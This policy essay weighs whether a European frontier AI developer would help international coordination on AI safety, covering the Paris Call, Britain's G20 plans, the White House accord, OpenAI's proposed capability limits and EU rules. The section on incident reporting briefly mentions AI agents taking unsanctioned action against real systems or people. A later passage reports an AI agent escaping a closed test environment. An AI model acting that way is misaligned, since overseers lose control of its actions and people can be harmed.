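Owning a capability can get a government or company included in safety agreements. In November 2026 Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to have ways of shutting their systems down, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Because Mistral signed, France was asking American companies to accept only what its own leading developer had accepted. The American companies might well have signed without Mistral, though, since a French president can gather AI executives even without a French developer.

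Britain has won attention mainly by testing other countries' models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the prime minister wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach a global AI agreement, and presents the country as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham offered other governments the help of the AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body. In the days before, he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their research, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

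Britain's position depends on access that others can withdraw, as the White House showed in September when it briefly got American companies to stop sending the institute new models. A state with its own frontier developer could at least keep its testers in practice. But the British case suggests that a good testing body can get a country included in safety discussions for far less than a frontier model costs.

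A new developer might also make the leaders more willing to accept limits. A company or country that expects to stay ahead permanently has little reason to accept one, but if it expects others to catch up, a limit that binds them too becomes more attractive. The United States accepted mutual limits over Galileo once it realised it could not stop Europe. In AI, however, Chinese developers have already made a lasting American monopoly unlikely, so a European developer further behind would give the leaders little extra reason to accept limits.

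European governments could also act as a trusted third party. *AI Preparedness*, by the think tank CFG, proposes that Europe supply the tools for checking an agreement between rivals, such as chip tracking and computer logs that nobody can secretly alter. CFG believes this would require real technical ability. A national developer would help Europe acquire that ability, but it might also make Europe a less acceptable inspector. OpenAI could reasonably worry about its secrets reaching Mistral, and China might not regard a group of American allies as neutral in any case. The broker role is therefore a better reason to fund testers and safety researchers than to fund a national developer.

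Even a good broker needs the main rivals to take part. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership through the G20 but warns that the United States and China must be involved. An earlier study from the same institute was more pessimistic. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), it argued that companies' control of the data on their models and rivalry between states block meaningful coordination, and that this would probably change only after a cross-border AI crisis.

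### The White House accord and the antitrust suit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

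The accord now has some deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These steps are useful, but they concern how each company runs itself and do not oblige any of them to slow down.

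The companies have a legal reason to be careful about making further promises to one another. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The subscribers treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work need not wait for an exemption.

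Adding a European developer would not remove this problem, but a law or treaty could, because companies would then be obeying a public rule instead of making a private agreement. Governments can therefore contribute to a slowdown even without a developer of their own.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would promise not to pass a given level of capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that led humanity to lose control of its future.

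Pachocki suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss is measured after pre-training, so it misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Developers could also game the measure, and such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement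 learning.

Open-weight models give some idea of how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading American models, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit, or between 16 and 34 months across Ivanov's range of 35% to 75%. Progress could be faster, because developers would move money from pre-training to methods the limit doesn't cover.

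Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Those details would be hard to settle between two American companies, and harder if Chinese developers had to accept them too.

### Where European developers take part

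European developers have taken almost no part in these American discussions. None signed the White House accord, and none trains models close to any likely first limit. Schwab and colleagues estimate that even Mistral has not yet used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the threshold for a frontier model under California's AI safety law.

National developers are more involved in the EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic signed it, as did Mistral and Domyn, the company leading the EUROPA consortium. In 2025 xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was listed as a signatory.

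The code's safety chapter covers models that could pose risks across society, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could do so. EUROPA's model would probably exceed that threshold but fall well short of California's. One of the code's commitments requires developers to name who oversees these risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides independent assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This is similar enough to the White House accord that an American company could probably meet much of both with the same staff.

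Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must follow the law behind it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and EU officials hoped for a global deal after the American midterm elections, according to Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission can question these companies because they sell in Europe, and could do so even if Mistral did not exist.

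### Five ways to organise it

Proposals for international cooperation range from a single Western developer to rules written by countries with no developer at all.

| Structure | Who joins | What binds them | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | The US government and the American developers | American law and public money | It concentrates power and could provoke other states to race |
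| US-led allied partnership | The United States, its allies and private companies | Terms agreed on joining, shared costs and the threat to leave | The United States still decides |
| Middle-power project | The EU with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | Joint funding and joint control | It costs a great deal and adds a developer |
| Intelsat-style body | Any state that invests, with the United States probably the largest | A treaty, with votes in proportion to investment | The biggest investor can use the rules against competitors |
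| Regulation without a developer | Any state or bloc with a large enough market | Access to that market | The regulator's own economy needs the product |

A single Western project would leave fewer parties to bargain with China. But Belfield ranks a purely national project below both private companies and an international project for avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. Other states might fear that the country running it would use advanced AI against them, and a government could use it to undermine democracy at home. Belfield also thinks nationalisation is unlikely, since buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce resistance.

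Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Allies would bring money, energy, researchers and parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield ranks an international project first on five of seven qualities, second on security and last on feasibility, though these rankings are one researcher's judgement. Belfield reasons that a joint project would have to tell its members when a big training run was starting and how much computing it would use. The project could then show some of the same evidence to China, and would find it harder to hide a surprise attack. More members could therefore make an agreement with a rival easier, provided they all belonged to the same project.

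The allies would have less control than the word "partnership" suggests. Belfield expects the United States to notify or consult them but make the decisions itself, and to keep the computers on American soil under American security. An unhappy ally could withdraw, but it would lose the computers it had helped pay for. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war, and Britain then built its own. After the order of June 2026, European governments would want a much firmer right of access than this arrangement would give them.

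Belfield suggests that if the United States refused to include its allies, they could threaten to build a project without it. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these resources would also slow the American project. But Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so the threat is only partly credible. CFG proposes a less confrontational version, a "CERN for AI" in which Europe and friendly countries would train their own models and study safety. Either version would add a developer, and reaching the frontier might cost about $500 billion, based on Leicht's estimate.

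Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has suggested the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model for an international project to build very advanced AI. Intelsat's voting system let the United States join without fear of being outvoted, and gave smaller states more than a right to be consulted. But Europe's experience with Intelsat was one reason it built Ariane. In AI, a rule like the one that protected Intelsat from competitors would help coordination by discouraging rival projects, but this would also make it least appealing to governments that wanted independence.

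Most middle powers have so far relied on weak regulation. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were binding law, and outside the European Union no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies set up to test models could act on what they found.

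Leicht argues that middle powers cannot do much better. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, enforcing it against American developers is politically risky, and international agreements won't bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry. Leicht recommends that these countries focus on how people use AI within their borders.

Researchers also disagree about whether European AI rules will spread abroad, as European data protection rules did. Some argue that a company can give European customers extra paperwork and sell the same model elsewhere without it. Others argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The two views partly agree, because the first makes an exception for rules that force a company to change a frontier model. Europe's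 influence on safety will depend on how often its rules require such changes.

Europe's large market gives it leverage, but using that leverage would hurt European companies. If the Commission blocked a leading American model, they would lose access as they did in June, this time by Europe's own decision. A decent domestic model would make the threat of a block more believable, because Europe could manage without the blocked model for a while. This may be the best coordination argument for a European fast follower, which would not have to match the frontier to serve this purpose.

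### Which AI problems resemble signal overlap?

The signal overlap that Europe and the United States dealt with in 2004 was measurable, cheap to fix and dangerous to both sides. Some AI safety problems meet these conditions far better than others.

| Problem | Can others measure it? | Is the remedy cheap? | Does it harm whoever causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported incidents | Partly, once developers agree what counts | Yes, apart from embarrassment and legal risk | Sometimes, because others can't warn it of similar faults |
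| Inadequate testing | Partly, if testers have access | Yes, compared with training a model | Often, because customers meet the faults first |
| Dangerous capabilities | Poorly | No | Mainly if there is a disaster |
| Training too fast | Partly, by monitoring chips | No | Mainly if there is a disaster |

Incident reporting comes closest to the navigation case. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed 19 occasions, across ten test runs, on which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Two frontier developers published similar accounts. Such reports take little effort to write and can help every other developer. Governments still have to agree on definitions, as the navigation engineers had to agree on how to calculate interference. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison showing that California's law and the EU's AI Act use different categories of harm.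 Neither law requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up small incidents that together reveal a serious problem.

A new developer would probably make incident reporting more useful, because it would have incidents of its own to report. Reporting also wouldn't need every developer's consent to start, because if one kept quiet, the others would still learn from those that report.

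Shared tests have similar advantages, and outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Access to the leading American models is harder to get, since a government may see a foreign tester as a security risk. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. European developers could help write and try out such standards even if their models were well behind the leading ones.

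Pausing AI development is expensive, whereas Europe gave up only a few centimetres of Galileo's accuracy in 2004 and later got most of it back. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. During a three-month pause, Anthropic would owe $3.75 billion in rent on its large cluster, although it could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

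An extra developer matters more the longer a pause lasts. The leaders might leave a European developer 24 months behind them out of a one-year pause, but they would have to include it in a two-year pause.

Capability limits create a different conflict. A developer far below the limit gives up nothing by signing and can keep improving while those at the limit wait. Followers should therefore favour a fixed limit, but it should appeal less to leaders as more followers become able to catch up. European developers would be easy to recruit, but their presence would give American companies another reason to hesitate.

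Capability is also much harder to measure than radio interference. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that current assessments of what models can do are often wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have only begun to compare measurements as the navigation engineers did. They have published their loss figures, but they don't yet agree that loss is the right thing to limit.

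Under Burnham's proposed G20 agreement, the "Manchester Compact", developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. Governments could agree on much of that soon. Burnham also wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. If that turned out to require slower development, the United States and China would have to make large sacrifices, and a European developer would have little influence over whether they did.
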